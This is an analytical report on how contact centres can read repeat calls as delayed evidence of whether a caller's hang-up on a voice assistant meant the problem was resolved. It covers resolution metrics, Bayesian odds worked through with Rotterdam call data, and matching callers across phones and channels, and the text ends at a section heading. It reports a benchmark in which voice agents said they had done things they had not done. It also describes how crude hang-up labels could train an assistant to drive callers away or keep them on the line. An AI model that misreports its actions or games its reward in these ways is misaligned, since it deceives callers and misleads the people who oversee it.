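# Repeat calls as delayed evidence of whether a hang-up meant resolution or failure

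## Why a hang-up is ambiguous and how contact centres define resolution

A voice assistant on a support line answers the phone, asks what the caller wants and tries to deal with it without a human agent. Many of these calls end when the caller hangs up. Take two of them. A woman rings her bank, hears her balance and puts the phone down, because the balance was all she wanted. A man rings the same bank, gets an error three times while entering his account number, and puts the phone down because he has had enough. Both calls can leave the same entry in the log: caller disconnected in the automated system. *Using Call Flow Milestones to Measure IVR Abandonment Rates*, a guide on a practitioners' forum, describes this as the ordinary state of the standard dashboards in Genesys Cloud, a call-centre platform. (IVR, for interactive voice response, is the trade's name for an automated phone menu.)

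One way to tell the two callers apart is to wait. If the man contacts the bank again the next day about the same thing, his first call probably failed, while the woman's may well have succeeded if she does not call back. How well this works depends on how often each kind of caller comes back. Most of the relevant research comes from call centres staffed by people and from online advertising, where a firm has to wait to learn whether a click led to a purchase, so using it for voice assistants means applying results from other settings.

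### Where in the call the caller hangs up

Even before any later evidence arrives, the point at which a caller leaves is a clue to why she left.

Hang-ups in the menu are the hardest to interpret. Peterson and Suhm (2005), in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, a Verizon patent on assessing call centres, give the example of a caller who replays a menu repeatedly because the options confuse her, then hangs up without getting any information. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* attributes some of this confusion to menus that use a company's internal vocabulary instead of the customer's. But callers also hang up in the menu because they have what they need. If the greeting announces a power cut in the caller's street, she may hang up after ten seconds with her question answered.

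Organisations tend to classify such cases by rule, and the rule can overstate how often automation helped the caller. According to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), the agency counts a menu hang-up as abandoned only if the caller gave no response and completed no task. That came to 3.8 million calls from May to September 2025. Over the full fiscal year, the agency counted 34.7 million callers as served by automation alone. A caller who pressed one key, got lost and hung up would not count as abandoned under this rule, and many such callers were probably counted as served. In The Senior Citizens League's *Social Security Announces Service Improvements, But Questions Remain*, Martin O'Malley, a former head of the agency, similarly complains that it appears to treat a call as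 answered whenever someone hangs up after hearing a recording. The audit found the agency's published figures accurate, which is compatible with his complaint, because a count can follow its definition exactly and still be weak evidence that callers got help.

A hang-up in the queue is easier to interpret than one in the menu, because the caller asked for a person and left before reaching one. The US tax agency, the IRS, distinguishes "primary" abandonments, where the caller disconnects before choosing an option and joining a queue, from "secondary" ones, where she gives up while waiting for a representative. This distinction appears in the agency's replies in *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, a set of recommendations from its internal watchdog, the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Counts of queue abandonments can also include calls that no caller abandoned.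 According to SSA OIG, the 21.3 million calls that SSA recorded as abandoned in the queue include callbacks that its staff never made and that the system cancelled at the end of the day. An unserved caller also does not always have an unsolved problem, since she may have found the answer on the website while waiting.

Hanging up after stating a request but before the assistant has dealt with it suggests failure but doesn't prove it. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2011), a study of an AT&T phone system, notes that the caller may be frustrated with the system, may dislike automation in general, or may have a child who has started crying. The researchers labelled all such calls "problematic" anyway, together with calls that a human operator took over and calls where the system failed at the task. About 33% of their 4,692 dialogues received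 that label, including an unknown number in which the caller hung up for reasons unrelated to the system.

If the assistant has just given an answer, as with the woman and her balance, a hang-up suggests success. But an answer can sound complete and be wrong, or the assistant can announce an action that it never carried out. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, a judge examined both the conversation and the record of what each agent did in the underlying systems. A conservative review of 1,290 failed criteria found at least 27 explicit mismatches between what the agent said and what it did, across 10 of the 11 agents. These were only 2.1% of the failures, but they are hard to detect from hang-ups, because a caller who wrongly believes her card is frozen will say thank you and leave just as she would if it were.

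Assistants' general success rates could provide starting odds that a hang-up meant resolution, but the available figures vary enormously with the task. Agents in *VAmoS Bench* completed 65.8% of simple calls and 52.2% of complex ones. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a harder successor, completion ranged from 17.3% for the weakest system to 44.7% for the best, and fell to 8.6% across all systems when a television was playing in the background. Simulated customers on deliberately hard calls are a poor guide to a bank's ordinary traffic, where many people just want their balance. Still, anyone who wants to count hang-ups as successes by default would need evidence from their own line first.

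Finally, a dropped line can look like a hang-up. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, found that 128 of 831 sampled calls (15%) had dropped or disconnected, and could not determine why. In its reply to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS says it cannot reliably tell whether the taxpayer, the representative or a technical fault ended a live conversation. SSA had no measure of dropped calls. A dropped line suggests that the caller's business was unfinished, but it gives almost no evidence of how well the assistant was doing until then.

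Better logging reduces this ambiguity. The Genesys guide recommends placing invisible markers, called milestones, along the call's path, so that the log shows whether a caller reached her balance. Peterson and Suhm reconstruct the full sequence of prompts and responses, including how often a caller asked for a repeat and whether any information reached her. Such a log distinguishes the two bank calls, but it shows only that the information was delivered, not whether it solved the caller's problem. For conversations with live agents, Peterson and Suhm preferred to have human transcribers judge whether the call had resolved anything.

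### Three measures of first-contact resolution

Call centres faced the same uncertainty with human agents long before voice assistants. They want to know their first-contact resolution (FCR), the share of problems they solve the first time the customer gets in touch. They commonly measure it by asking the customer, asking the agent, or checking whether the customer came back.

Asking the customer is the most direct way to find out whether a call resolved the issue, but surveys miss many callers. At SSA, 87% of the callers who answered the survey question said that the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. However, SSA OIG notes that callers who only used the automated system get no post-call survey, so the figure leaves out the 34.7 million people whose calls are most like calls to a voice assistant. Few people reply to the surveys that do go out; the Taxpayer Advocate Service's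 *Improving IRS Telephone Service* reports that 4,721 people, or about 1.9%, responded to one IRS survey. A survey at the end of a call also cannot reach callers who have already hung up in irritation, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service notes that IRS surveys miss some unsuccessful calls for this reason.

The IRS surveys users of its voicebot, asking whether they were satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with their issue. The survey is optional, and callers take it while still on the line, before they can know whether the help worked. These are stronger objections than the watchdog's, which is that the survey measures only satisfaction, because the third question is about whether the bot helped.

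Agents' reports have the advantage of covering every call, since the agent ticks a box at the end. Call Centre Helper's *The Difference Between Measuring Repeat Contacts and First Contact Resolution* gives two reasons to distrust these reports. An agent may mark cases as resolved to improve the figures. Probably more often, the agent sincerely believes the case is resolved, but the fix fails when the customer tries it at home. For a voice assistant, the equivalent is the system's own record that it completed the task. The mismatches in *VAmoS Bench* are a reason to check any such record against what happened in the account.

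The third measure treats a contact as resolved if no repeat contact follows. In the IRS version, described by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a phone call or office visit counts as resolved if the taxpayer makes no other call or visit within 90 days. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and covers everyone the agency can identify, but it can misclassify both resolved and unresolved contacts. If a taxpayer calls in March about a refund and in May about a change of address, the March call counts as unresolved even if the refund question was answered. The measure also counts a call as resolved when the taxpayer gave up and never called again.

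### Surveys or call logs

People in the industry disagree about which of these to trust. A Call Centre Helper article favours asking the customer. It quotes Alex Mead, a customer-service director, who argues that a case should count as resolved only when the customer confirms it, and that follow-up contacts are "far too often new contacts" that distort the number. The article recommends asking after a few days, so that the customer has had time to try the solution. It also reports a 2015 poll in which 28% of contact centres said they measured FCR through repeat contacts. It attributes this to the convenience of using data the phone system already holds.

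Eyl, in *Repeat calls versus first-contact resolution*, takes the opposite view, drawing on his work with North American utilities. He grants that only a customer can say whether an issue was resolved, but he objects to basing a number that affects somebody's pay on small samples and low response rates. He would rather count how often each customer calls in a given period, whatever the reason. He also thinks "resolution" is sometimes the wrong thing to ask about. For example, an agent can explain a high bill and offer a payment plan but usually cannot lower the bill. The customer might say the issue was not resolved, even though the agent could hardly have done better.

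Mead's position seems right for a single call with a survey answer given a few days later, because the customer knows whether the problem was resolved and the log doesn't show it. But it is not much use for labelling every hang-up on a voice line, because nearly all of those calls have no survey answer, and bad calls are overrepresented among those without one. Logs are therefore needed to cover all the calls, with surveys to check a sample, particularly since the two can give quite different figures for the same centre.

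Contact centres have not settled on a standard definition of resolution. Eyl describes spending months getting utilities to agree on a method, with disputes over how long the repeat-call period should be and whether a call about a different issue counts against the centre. OpsDog's *First Call Resolution Rate*, a definition from a seller of benchmarking data, requires that the agent close the call without a transfer and that the customer make no further contact about the same issue within 10 business days. The IRS uses 90 days and counts any contact. Under such different definitions, two centres with identical service could report very different resolution rates.

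OpsDog's definition also excludes calls resolved inside the automated menu, which matters more here because those are the calls in question. A voice assistant could handle half of a bank's calls perfectly and add nothing to this measure. According to *Revise the IRS Level of Service Metrics on Telephone Lines*, the IRS's Level of Service figure also excluded calls that automation resolved, along with calls that disconnected before entering a queue.

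Contact centres measure automated calls by containment, the share that never reach an agent. OpsDog's *IVR/VRU Containment Rate* refers to calls "handled and resolved entirely" by the system. Interactions, which sells automated phone assistants and so has a commercial interest in the matter, says that in practice many firms also count abandoned calls as contained. Under that method, a caller who gets stuck and hangs up improves the score, and both the woman and the man at the bank count as successes.

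### Resolution as a probability

In operations research, *Managing Response Time in a Call-Routing Problem with Service Failure* (de Véricourt and Zhou, 2005) defines an agent's call resolution probability, *p*, as the chance that the customer is satisfied and does not call back about the same problem. In the model, a customer who finishes a call leaves for good with probability *p* and calls back with probability 1 − *p*. In the basic version, she calls back immediately. The motivating case was a European telecoms company whose customers had to talk to more than three agents on average to get one problem solved. If *p* were the same for every agent and every call, the average number of calls per problem would be 1/*p*, so an average above three would put *p* below one third.

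The definition combines being satisfied with not calling back, but a dissatisfied customer may not call back either. De Véricourt and Zhou exclude this case by assuming that dissatisfied customers call back "instead of simply defecting". That simplification is reasonable for their problem, deciding which agent should take the next call. But it leaves out the hardest case in labelling hang-ups, so anyone who uses *p* for a voice assistant has to account for customers who give up without calling back.

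They also distinguish retrials from callbacks. A retrial comes from a customer who never got through, for instance because the line was busy, while a callback comes from one who has already received service. In the terms used for call data below, a new call after an abandoned call is a redial, and a new call after an answered call is a reconnect. With human agents, the two are easy to tell apart because either somebody answered or nobody did. A voice assistant answers every call, so a caller who leaves halfway through the dialogue has technically been answered but has received no service. Logging her next call as a reconnect would count her as someone the company has already helped.

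### Why a training system needs a verdict on each hang-up

A company that wants its assistant to improve from its own calls has to turn each call into training data. The simplest form is a label, such as "solved" or "not solved". People cannot grade millions of calls by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on the labelled calls to predict the grade from the conversation. It might give 0.9 to a call that resembles past successes and 0.2 to one that resembles past failures. These scores serve as rewards, which are numbers that training uses to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward model can be no more accurate than its labels, except where errors in the labels happen to cancel out.

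A company that can't tell which hang-ups were successes could label them all as solved. The assistant would then be rewarded as much for exasperating the man as for informing the woman, and training could push it towards whatever makes people leave soonest. The company could instead label them all as failures, as the AT&T researchers did with theirs. The woman's quick, successful call would then count against the assistant, which might learn to hold callers on the line until they say they are happy. Or the company could discard the hang-ups and train the assistant only on calls with an explicit ending, where the caller said thank you or demanded a human. But callers who say how they feel are not representative, and the assistant would learn nothing from the others.

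Evaluators can resolve this ambiguity in simulations because the caller's goal is written in advance. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, the simulated caller uses the same action to hang up when the agent has confirmed that her request is resolved and when it has made no progress for five consecutive turns. The hang-up itself is as ambiguous as one on a real phone line, but the evaluator can check whether the caller got what she wanted. After a real call, only the caller knows whether she did.

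## What a repeat call reveals about the earlier hang-up

Suppose the man who hung up on his bank's assistant calls again that afternoon. His second call makes it more likely that the first one failed, but only to the extent that people call again more often after failed calls than after successful ones.

### Updating the odds of failure

Let *f* be the probability that a caller returns after a failed call, and *s* the probability that she returns after a successful one. Both refer to returns within an attribution window, the period after a call during which a new contact counts as evidence about it. Before the window opens, the company has some estimate of the chance that the call failed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance of failure once the caller has returned:

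P(failed | return) = *f* × P(failed) / P(return)

The chance that the call succeeded has the same form:

P(solved | return) = *s* × P(solved) / P(return)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(return):

P(failed | return) / P(solved | return) = [P(failed) / P(solved)] × (*f* / *s*)

The left side is the odds of failure after a return, and the term in square brackets is the odds before it. (Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 75%.) A return therefore multiplies the odds of failure by the likelihood ratio *f* / *s*. If the caller has not returned by the end of the window, the same steps give a multiplier of (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*), which is below 1 whenever failed callers return more often than satisfied ones.

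The call-routing model of de Véricourt and Zhou in effect sets *f* to 1 and *s* to 0, so a return would prove failure and silence would prove success. In practice, some callers don't call back even though their problem remains unsolved, and some call again after it has been solved.

### Return rates on two Rotterdam phone lines

Published figures for how often people call again are scarce. *On the estimation of the true demand in call centers with redials and reconnects* (Ding, Koole and van der Mei, 2015) uses 498,508 records of calls answered by human agents for the municipality of Rotterdam between 1 April and 29 September 2012. Each record held the date and time, the caller's phone number, the line chosen from the menu, the agent's number, and when the agent answered and the call ended. The study treats each phone number as one person. About 20% of callers withheld their numbers, which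 is a general problem for matching calls.

The analysis excluded weekends and weeks with holidays, which left 22 weeks. It focused on two lines, A and B, because some of the other lines mixed several kinds of question, and some merged or changed their names during the six months. For each line, it counted redials, which follow abandoned calls, and reconnects, which follow answered ones. All remaining calls were "fresh", meaning first attempts.

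| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 41,624 | 28,526 |
| Fresh calls | 36,515 | 23,782 |
| Redials | 2,142 | 1,117 |
| Reconnects | 2,967 | 3,627 |
| Redial probability | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Reconnect probability | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Most people who called again did so on the same day, usually soon after the first call, though a few waited one or two days. Ding and colleagues treated anyone who called on a later day as a new caller, so a window longer than one day would give somewhat higher probabilities. The probabilities varied little over the working week. On line A, the redial probability ranged from 0.43 on Fridays to 0.52 on Mondays and Tuesdays, and the reconnect probability stayed between 0.07 and 0.09.

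Ding's doctoral thesis, *Workforce Management in Call Centers* (2016), uses the same records and reports the delays for one type of call that made up nearly 40% of the total. Callers who redialled on the same day did so after 41 minutes on average, and those who reconnected took 53 minutes. These averages are so close that the delay does little to distinguish the two groups. If both delays followed the exponential curves that Ding fits to them, even an instant return would multiply the odds that the first call was abandoned by only about 1.3, on top of the ratio of the return probabilities. Ding also found that agents spent slightly longer on reconnects than on fresh calls, 5.35 minutes against 5.14, and suggests that people who reconnect may have harder questions.

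*RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can predict the effects of changing a company, uses the same pair of probabilities with a 24-hour window. It draws on call-centre archives that include the consumer-loan line of a US bank from 2001 to 2003. Using the half of the calls with identified callers, it estimates how often people call again after an abandoned call and after an answered one. The 24-hour window includes people who give up in the evening and ring the next morning, whom a same-day count misses.

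### A worked example

The Rotterdam study did not record whether any call solved the caller's problem. As a rough substitute, we can use the redial probability as the chance of calling back after a failed call, and the reconnect probability as the chance of calling back after a successful one. If we also assume that a hang-up is equally likely to mean failure or success, the odds start at 1.

On line A, a repeat call multiplies the odds of failure by 0.49 / 0.08, or about 6.1, which raises the probability of failure from 0.50 to 6.1 / 7.1, or 0.86. The absence of a repeat call multiplies the odds by 0.51 / 0.92, or about 0.55, and the probability falls only to 0.36. A repeat call is weaker evidence on line B, because fewer abandoned callers redial and more answered callers reconnect. It multiplies the odds by 2.9 and raises the probability to 0.74, while its absence multiplies the odds by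 0.70 and lowers the probability to 0.41.

On both lines, a return is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Half or more of the callers who failed don't call back that day, so the silent group includes many failures. If 500 of 1,000 hang-ups on line A are failures, about 245 of those callers return and 255 don't. Of the 500 successful callers, 40 return and 460 don't. A company that labelled every return a failure and every silence a success would get 295 of the 1,000 labels wrong, and 255 of those errors would be failures recorded as successes. On line B it would get 370 wrong, which is still fewer than the 500 it would get wrong by giving every hang-up the same label.

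A return shifts the odds more than silence does exactly when the two return rates, *f* and *s*, add up to less than 1. The sum is 0.57 on line A and 0.54 on line B. But for an essential service, 90% of failed callers might ring again, along with 20% of the others. A return would then multiply the odds of failure by 4.5, while silence would divide them by 8, so silence would be good evidence that the call had worked.

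The starting odds of failure matter as much as the multipliers, and they depend on the point at which the caller hung up and the kind of task. The table gives the probability of failure for three starting points, using the same Rotterdam rates.

| Probability of failure before waiting | Line A, after a return | Line A, after silence | Line B, after a return | Line B, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
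| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

If the woman hangs up just after hearing her balance, the company might reasonably start with a 0.20 probability that her call failed. If she calls again on a line like B, her first call is still more likely to have succeeded than failed. For the man who hung up after three errors, the company might start at 0.80, and his call probably failed even if he never calls again. A rule based only on whether the caller called back would give both calls the less likely label.

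The Rotterdam counts show the same effect in real data. On line A, callers who hung up before an agent answered were six times as likely to call again as callers who were answered, but 58% of the repeat calls came from people whose earlier call had been answered. On line B, 76% did. Agents answered roughly nine calls in ten, so the small share of answered callers who called again outnumbered the large share of abandoned callers who did.

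### How far the Rotterdam rates carry over

Callers who abandon a queue know that they received no help, whereas callers who hang up on a voice assistant may have half an answer or believe a wrong one. If the assistant says it has frozen a caller's card but hasn't, the caller has no reason to ring back until someone else uses the card. Other callers may decide that the assistant can't help them and go to a branch. Both possibilities would make a repeat call less likely after a failed assistant call than after an abandoned queue. But an assistant that answers immediately makes it easy to try again, which could make repeat calls more likely. Nobody seems to have published measurements of *f* and *s* for people who hang up on a voice assistant, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

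The reconnect probability also only approximates *s*, because some answered calls solved nothing. Suppose that 10% of the answered calls on line B failed, and that those callers returned as often as callers who abandoned, with probability 0.40. They would account for 0.04 of the overall 0.14. The remaining 0.10 would come from the 90% of calls that succeeded, so *s* would be about 0.11. The multiplier for a return would then be 3.6 instead of 2.9, and from even odds the probability of failure would be 0.78 instead of 0.74.

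But that calculation assumes that people return as readily after a bad answer as after no answer. If only 25% of people returned after a bad answer, *f* for these calls would be 0.25 and *s* about 0.13. The multiplier would drop to about 2.0 and the probability of failure to 0.66. The 10% and the 25% are invented, but they show how using the mixed reconnect rate could understate or overstate the evidence a return provides.

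*Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (Ding, Remerova and colleagues, 2018) models two kinds of repeat call. Callers who abandon the queue redial after a random delay with probability *p*, and otherwise the centre loses them. Callers who finish a conversation reconnect with probability *q*. The model assumes that neither probability depends on the caller's experience, including how long she waited and how often she has already called. This assumption makes it easier to predict how many calls will arrive, but it prevents the model from showing whether a hang-up meant resolution or failure. If people reconnected equally often after good and bad answers, a reconnect would carry no information about the answer.

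A company could measure *f* and *s* on its own line by asking a sample of callers, a few days after they hang up, whether the problem was solved, and counting how many in each group call back. The sample has to be fairly large because callers whose problem was solved rarely return. At line A's rates, a sample of 100 failures and 100 successes would include only about 8 successful callers who return, and the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier would run from roughly 3 to 12. With 500 of each, it would run from about 4.5 to 8.4. These intervals cover only sampling error, not any bias from missing the people who ignore surveys.

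### Why anonymous call counts are not enough

Many call centres don't know who is calling or don't keep that information, so they have only daily counts of abandoned and answered calls. Ding and colleagues wanted to use these counts to estimate how likely callers were to call again, because managers need the number of fresh calls to plan staffing. In one of their simulations with 20 agents on duty, 3,705 fresh calls grew to 5,669 calls in a day as people kept redialling and reconnecting. With 40 agents, almost the same number of fresh calls grew to only 4,628, so a high call count may reflect many customers, bad service, or both.

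They start from an accounting identity. Every call is a fresh call, a redial or a reconnect, and every call ends up either abandoned or answered. If *A* is the number of abandoned calls in a day, *C* the number of answered calls and *F* the number of fresh calls, then, apart from random variation:

*A* + *C* = *F* + *pA* + *qC*

Rearranging gives:

*F* = (1 − *p*)*A* + (1 − *q*)*C*

The manager observes *A* and *C* over many days and wants to know *F*, *p* and *q*. But the equation still holds if *F*, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q* are all multiplied by the same constant, so many values of *F*, *p* and *q* fit the data equally well.

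For example, suppose a centre gets 1,000 fresh calls a day, with a redial probability of 0.5 and a reconnect probability of 0.2. It might record 400 abandoned and 1,000 answered calls on a well-staffed day, and 800 and 750 on a badly staffed one. Both days also fit a centre with 1,250 fresh calls a day, a redial probability of 0.375 and no reconnects. In the first centre, using the same stand-ins as before, a return multiplies the odds of failure by 2.5. In the second, a return would prove failure, because satisfied callers never return. A manager cannot work out which of the two centres he runs from anonymous counts, however many he collects.

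Such counts do determine how much weight to give silence, meaning the absence of a repeat call. The multiplier for silence is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*), and the common constant cancels out, leaving 0.625 in both versions of the example. The counts are therefore enough to weigh silence but not a repeat call, which is the stronger evidence.

Knowing one of the three quantities solves the problem. Ding and colleagues supplied the true reconnect probability for each Rotterdam line, hid the callers' identities from their method, and estimated the rest. Their estimated redial probabilities were 0.54 for line A and 0.49 for line B, compared with true values of 0.49 and 0.40. Their estimates of daily fresh calls were off by 2.6% and 3.0%. In the worked example, these estimates would put the probability of failure after a return at 0.87 and 0.78 instead of 0.86 and 0.74, which is close enough for many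 purposes.

They suggest finding the reconnect probability by putting enough agents on duty for a day to answer nearly every call and having each agent write down the caller's name. This can't be done for redials, because a centre often has no record of who abandoned. Even with a good reconnect probability, anonymous counts give only averages for the whole line. Labelling a particular hang-up requires knowing whether that caller came back.

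### Reasons for calling again

After a failed call, people call again because they still need what they called for. Some hung up before an agent answered, so they never got to ask their question. Others spoke to an agent but may have found that the agent's solution didn't work, which is one of the reasons Ding and colleagues give for reconnects.

A common reason to call again after a successful call is to check on progress. A woman reports a broken street lamp, the city logs the report correctly, and she calls two days later to ask when someone will come. She might also call back about something unrelated. The Rotterdam records contain nothing about why someone called except the line they chose, so all of these calls count as reconnects.

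McKinsey's *Why are your customers calling you again* reports that about 20% of calls to a large US energy company were repeats. It lists possible explanations, including bills that customers can't understand, multiple issues that one call can't resolve, and checks on an order. Confusing bills make it harder to label the earlier call. If an agent explains a confusing bill well in March and an equally confusing one arrives in April, the April call is evidence of a problem with the bill, but hardly evidence of how well the agent handled the March call. Penalising a voice assistant for that repeat call wouldn't teach it to handle calls better.

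Some repeat contacts don't clearly show whether the first one succeeded or failed. Customer Experience Insight, a trade site reporting on research by the consultancy Gartner, attributes 45% of repeat contacts to related questions that the first contact should have covered but didn't. The woman at the bank might hear her balance, notice an hour later that it is lower than she expected, and call back to ask about a fee. The assistant answered her question, but the bank has to decide whether the assistant should also have mentioned the fee. Until it does, people labelling these calls will disagree about them.

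The mix of reasons determines *s*. A line where people mostly ask for balances may have few callers checking on progress, while one that handles insurance claims probably has many. A return would then be strong evidence of failure on the balance line and weak evidence on the claims line, even if the assistant were equally good on both. The reconnect rates of 0.08 and 0.14 in Rotterdam differ by a factor of almost two within one organisation. Estimating the return probabilities for each type of task is safer than using one pair for the whole company.

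### Service quality and the decision to retry

A repeat call is useful evidence about an answered call only if people call back more often after poor service. In *Understanding Customer Retrials in Call Centers*, Hu, Allon and Bassamboo (2022) tested this with call-by-call records from a bank's contact centre. Luce (2023) describes the data in a university summary of the work, *New Research Identifies Service Frameworks to Improve Customer Service*. Hu and colleagues use "retrial" to mean a renewed attempt after a contact that didn't resolve the matter satisfactorily. This is broader than de Véricourt and Zhou's usage because it includes new attempts after calls that an agent answered.

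The centre had three groups of agents whose service differed in quality, and it placed waiting customers in the queues for these groups one after another. Hu and colleagues used this arrangement to separate the effect of a good answer from that of a quick one. Their structural model treats each recorded action as a choice and estimates the preferences that would best explain it. In the model, a waiting customer repeatedly decides whether to hold or hang up, and a customer who is off the line with her problem unsolved repeatedly decides whether to call again. The model is dynamic, meaning that customers consider what may happen later when they make each decision, and it lets preferences differ between customers.

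The estimates confirmed that better service and faster pickup both reduce retrials. Private customers cared more about quality and less about speed than business customers did. The model also predicted that matching agents to customer types or changing the mix of agents could raise customer surplus (the value customers get from the service minus the cost of waiting) by up to 14.4% for business customers and 14.9% for private ones. The bank would have to try these changes to confirm the gains.

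This supports using returns as labels better than the Rotterdam rates do, because it ties the decision to call again to service quality. The study estimates preferences over service and waiting, not how often people return after a solved or an unsolved call, so it doesn't supply *f* and *s* directly. The difference between customer types also matters, because if a voice assistant picks up every call at once, slow pickup should cause few returns and quality should account for a larger share of them. But this is inferred from calls to human agents, and it may not hold for a caller whose main complaint is that she got a machine.

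The online supplement to Hu and colleagues' study shows how much the customer types differ. It compares their full model with simpler ones by log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which values closer to zero are better. The full model scored about −3.7 million. The score worsened to −4.6 million when all three agent groups had the same parameters, and to −7.0 million when private and business customers did. A company that pools both types of customer when it estimates return probabilities may therefore get a multiplier that is wrong for both.

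The bank's records didn't mark which calls were retrials, so the researchers inferred them from timing. They classified a call as a retrial when a customer suddenly began calling more often. One customer in the supplement had been calling at intervals of several days, for instance 18 days and then 3.2 days. When he called again after 0.2 days, they counted that call as a retrial. They then used a second test to estimate how long such bursts lasted for each customer. This man's calls were unusually frequent for two days after a previous call but not on the third, so any call he made within two days of a retrial also counted as a retrial.

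To check the method, Hu and colleagues used calls for which the bank had recorded the customer's request. They counted a call as a true retrial if it had the same request as the one before. The timing method identified 90.5% of the 511,744 true retrials and correctly excluded 77% of the 956,064 calls with a different request from the one before (the supplement calls these "retrials" as well, evidently by mistake). Overall, it classified 82% of the calls correctly. But the 23% it failed to exclude comes to about 220,000 calls, so nearly a third of the calls it marked as retrials concerned something else. The main findings held when the researchers re-estimated the model on misclassified episodes alone, so these errors are less worrying for conclusions about customer preferences in general than for a company that needs the right label on each call.

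Even the recorded request is an imperfect check. The researchers' list of requests includes the value of a securities portfolio and exchange-rate quotes. If a customer asks for her portfolio's value on Monday and again on Tuesday, her second call counts as a retrial because the request is the same, although the bank may have answered her perfectly both times.

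## Matching a later contact to the earlier call, including on other channels

A repeat call is evidence only if the company connects it to the earlier one. Suppose the man who hung up on his bank's assistant on Monday calls again on Tuesday from his work phone. The bank has to recognize that the same man called both times about the same problem, and then record the connection. At each step it can miss a real return or link two unrelated calls.

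### Identifying the caller

Most systems start with the phone number, because it arrives with the call. BoldDesk, a customer-support platform, matches only exact numbers and creates a new contact when it finds no match. Under that rule, the man's call from work would open a second record, and his Monday call would appear to have no follow-up. Puzzel's *First call resolution / repeat callers?*, a help page from a contact-centre software company, also warns that one person may call from a mobile, a work phone and a home phone. Number matching also fails for callers who withhold their numbers, as about 20% did in Rotterdam.

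Matching calls by phone number creates false links when people share a number. If a woman calls the bank from the family landline and her husband calls an hour later about his own card, his call looks like a repeat of hers. Hundreds of employees behind an office switchboard may show the same number. Comparing voices could distinguish the husband from the wife, but the bank would have to store its customers' voices as identifiers.

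An account login avoids most of these errors. If the man logs in on both days, the company can match the two contacts even if he uses different phones. Twilio's *Identity Resolution*, a guide from a communications software vendor, recommends checking identifiers in order of reliability and stopping at the first match. Its example starts with the customer's ID in the company's own systems, then email address, then phone number, which can change or pass to someone else.

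Suppose a man calls his bank on Monday and hangs up because he got an error three times while entering his account number. The bank can identify callers who get past the login but has only a phone number for those who don't, so it is more likely to miss the link to a later contact when the first call failed. It can recover some of these links. When the man logs in on Tuesday, the bank can check whether any recent calls came from the mobile number on his account. Expertflow's *Client Identity Resolution* describes a similar lookup, in which a platform uses a phone number to find the record of a customer who previously sent an email.

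A case number identifies both the person and the problem, if the caller has one and quotes it. People who hang up halfway through a call usually won't have received one.

### Deciding whether the problem is the same

The simplest way to check whether two calls are about the same topic is to compare their labels, such as a menu choice or a code that an agent picked. *How Do You Measure Repeat Call Rate?* (Pearce, 2022) answers a question from a centre that counts calls from the same account with the same tag. Puzzel suggests that agents could record the connection themselves by clicking an option such as "Existing case – re-opened".

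Labels are riskier when a voice assistant assigns them. Suppose it mistakes "my card is blocked" for a request for a new card, and the caller hangs up. On the second call, a human agent correctly tags the call as a blocked card. Because the tags differ, the bank doesn't link the calls, so the misunderstanding that made the first call fail also hides the failure. Menu choices have a similar weakness, because someone who wasn't helped by one option may well try another. Comparing what the caller said on each call is safer than comparing how the system classified it.

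Software can match a later contact to an earlier call by turning each transcript or summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the two embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Work on other kinds of support text suggests that this method will match some contacts about different problems and miss some about the same problem.

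*Mining Issue Trackers* (2024) compared linked reports in a software project's bug tracker. Its results cast doubt on whether similarity alone can distinguish duplicate reports from those related in other ways. It also found that embeddings from BERT, a language model, gave consistently higher similarity scores than an older method based on word frequencies. A company that changes its embedding method has to choose its cut-off again, because a score of 0.8 no longer means the same thing.

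*A Roadmap towards Intelligent Operations for Reliable Cloud Computing Systems* (2023) describes the opposite error. When a cloud service fails, customers who use different parts of it see different symptoms and describe them differently, so matching tickets by similarity can fail to link those with the same cause. The paper proposes linking them through the alerts that the failure triggered. The man at the bank might say on Monday that the system won't take his account number, and on Tuesday ask why a payment bounced. The two call summaries would have little in common, even though he called about the bounced payment both times. The bank could link the calls through his account, where one failed payment preceded both.

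If the assistant recognises the number, it could also open the second call by asking, "Are you calling about the same thing as yesterday?" Answering takes the caller a few seconds, and the answer is probably better evidence than a similarity score.

### One product's two repeat-call measures

Webster's *First Call Resolution (FCR)* documents a call-centre dashboard that matches calls both by caller number and by issue. The first measure gives the percentage of inbound calls whose caller made contact only once in the chosen period. The second compares call summaries and counts a call as resolved if the caller rang only once or if the repeat calls were about different issues. The user sets how similar two calls must be to count as the same issue, and can open individual calls to check the links by hand.

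The second measure only removes repeats that the first one found. The similarity check can't identify a repeat caller who used a second phone, because the dashboard counts him as two people who each called once. Raising the similarity threshold can only raise the reported resolution rate or leave it unchanged, so a manager whose bonus depends on that rate has a reason to set it high.

The dashboard's figures also don't translate directly into labels for individual calls. Suppose 90 customers call once and 10 call twice, making 110 calls. By the caller-number definition, the resolution rate is 90 / 110, or 82%, because both calls from each repeat caller count against the centre. But the second call may have solved the problem. To label calls, a company should link each one to the next contact about the same problem and count that contact only against the earlier call. Pearce's article likewise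 recommends taking a day's calls and checking who rings back later. Storing how the company identified the caller and how similar the calls were would also let it apply a different rule later without repeating the matching.

### How linking errors change the evidence

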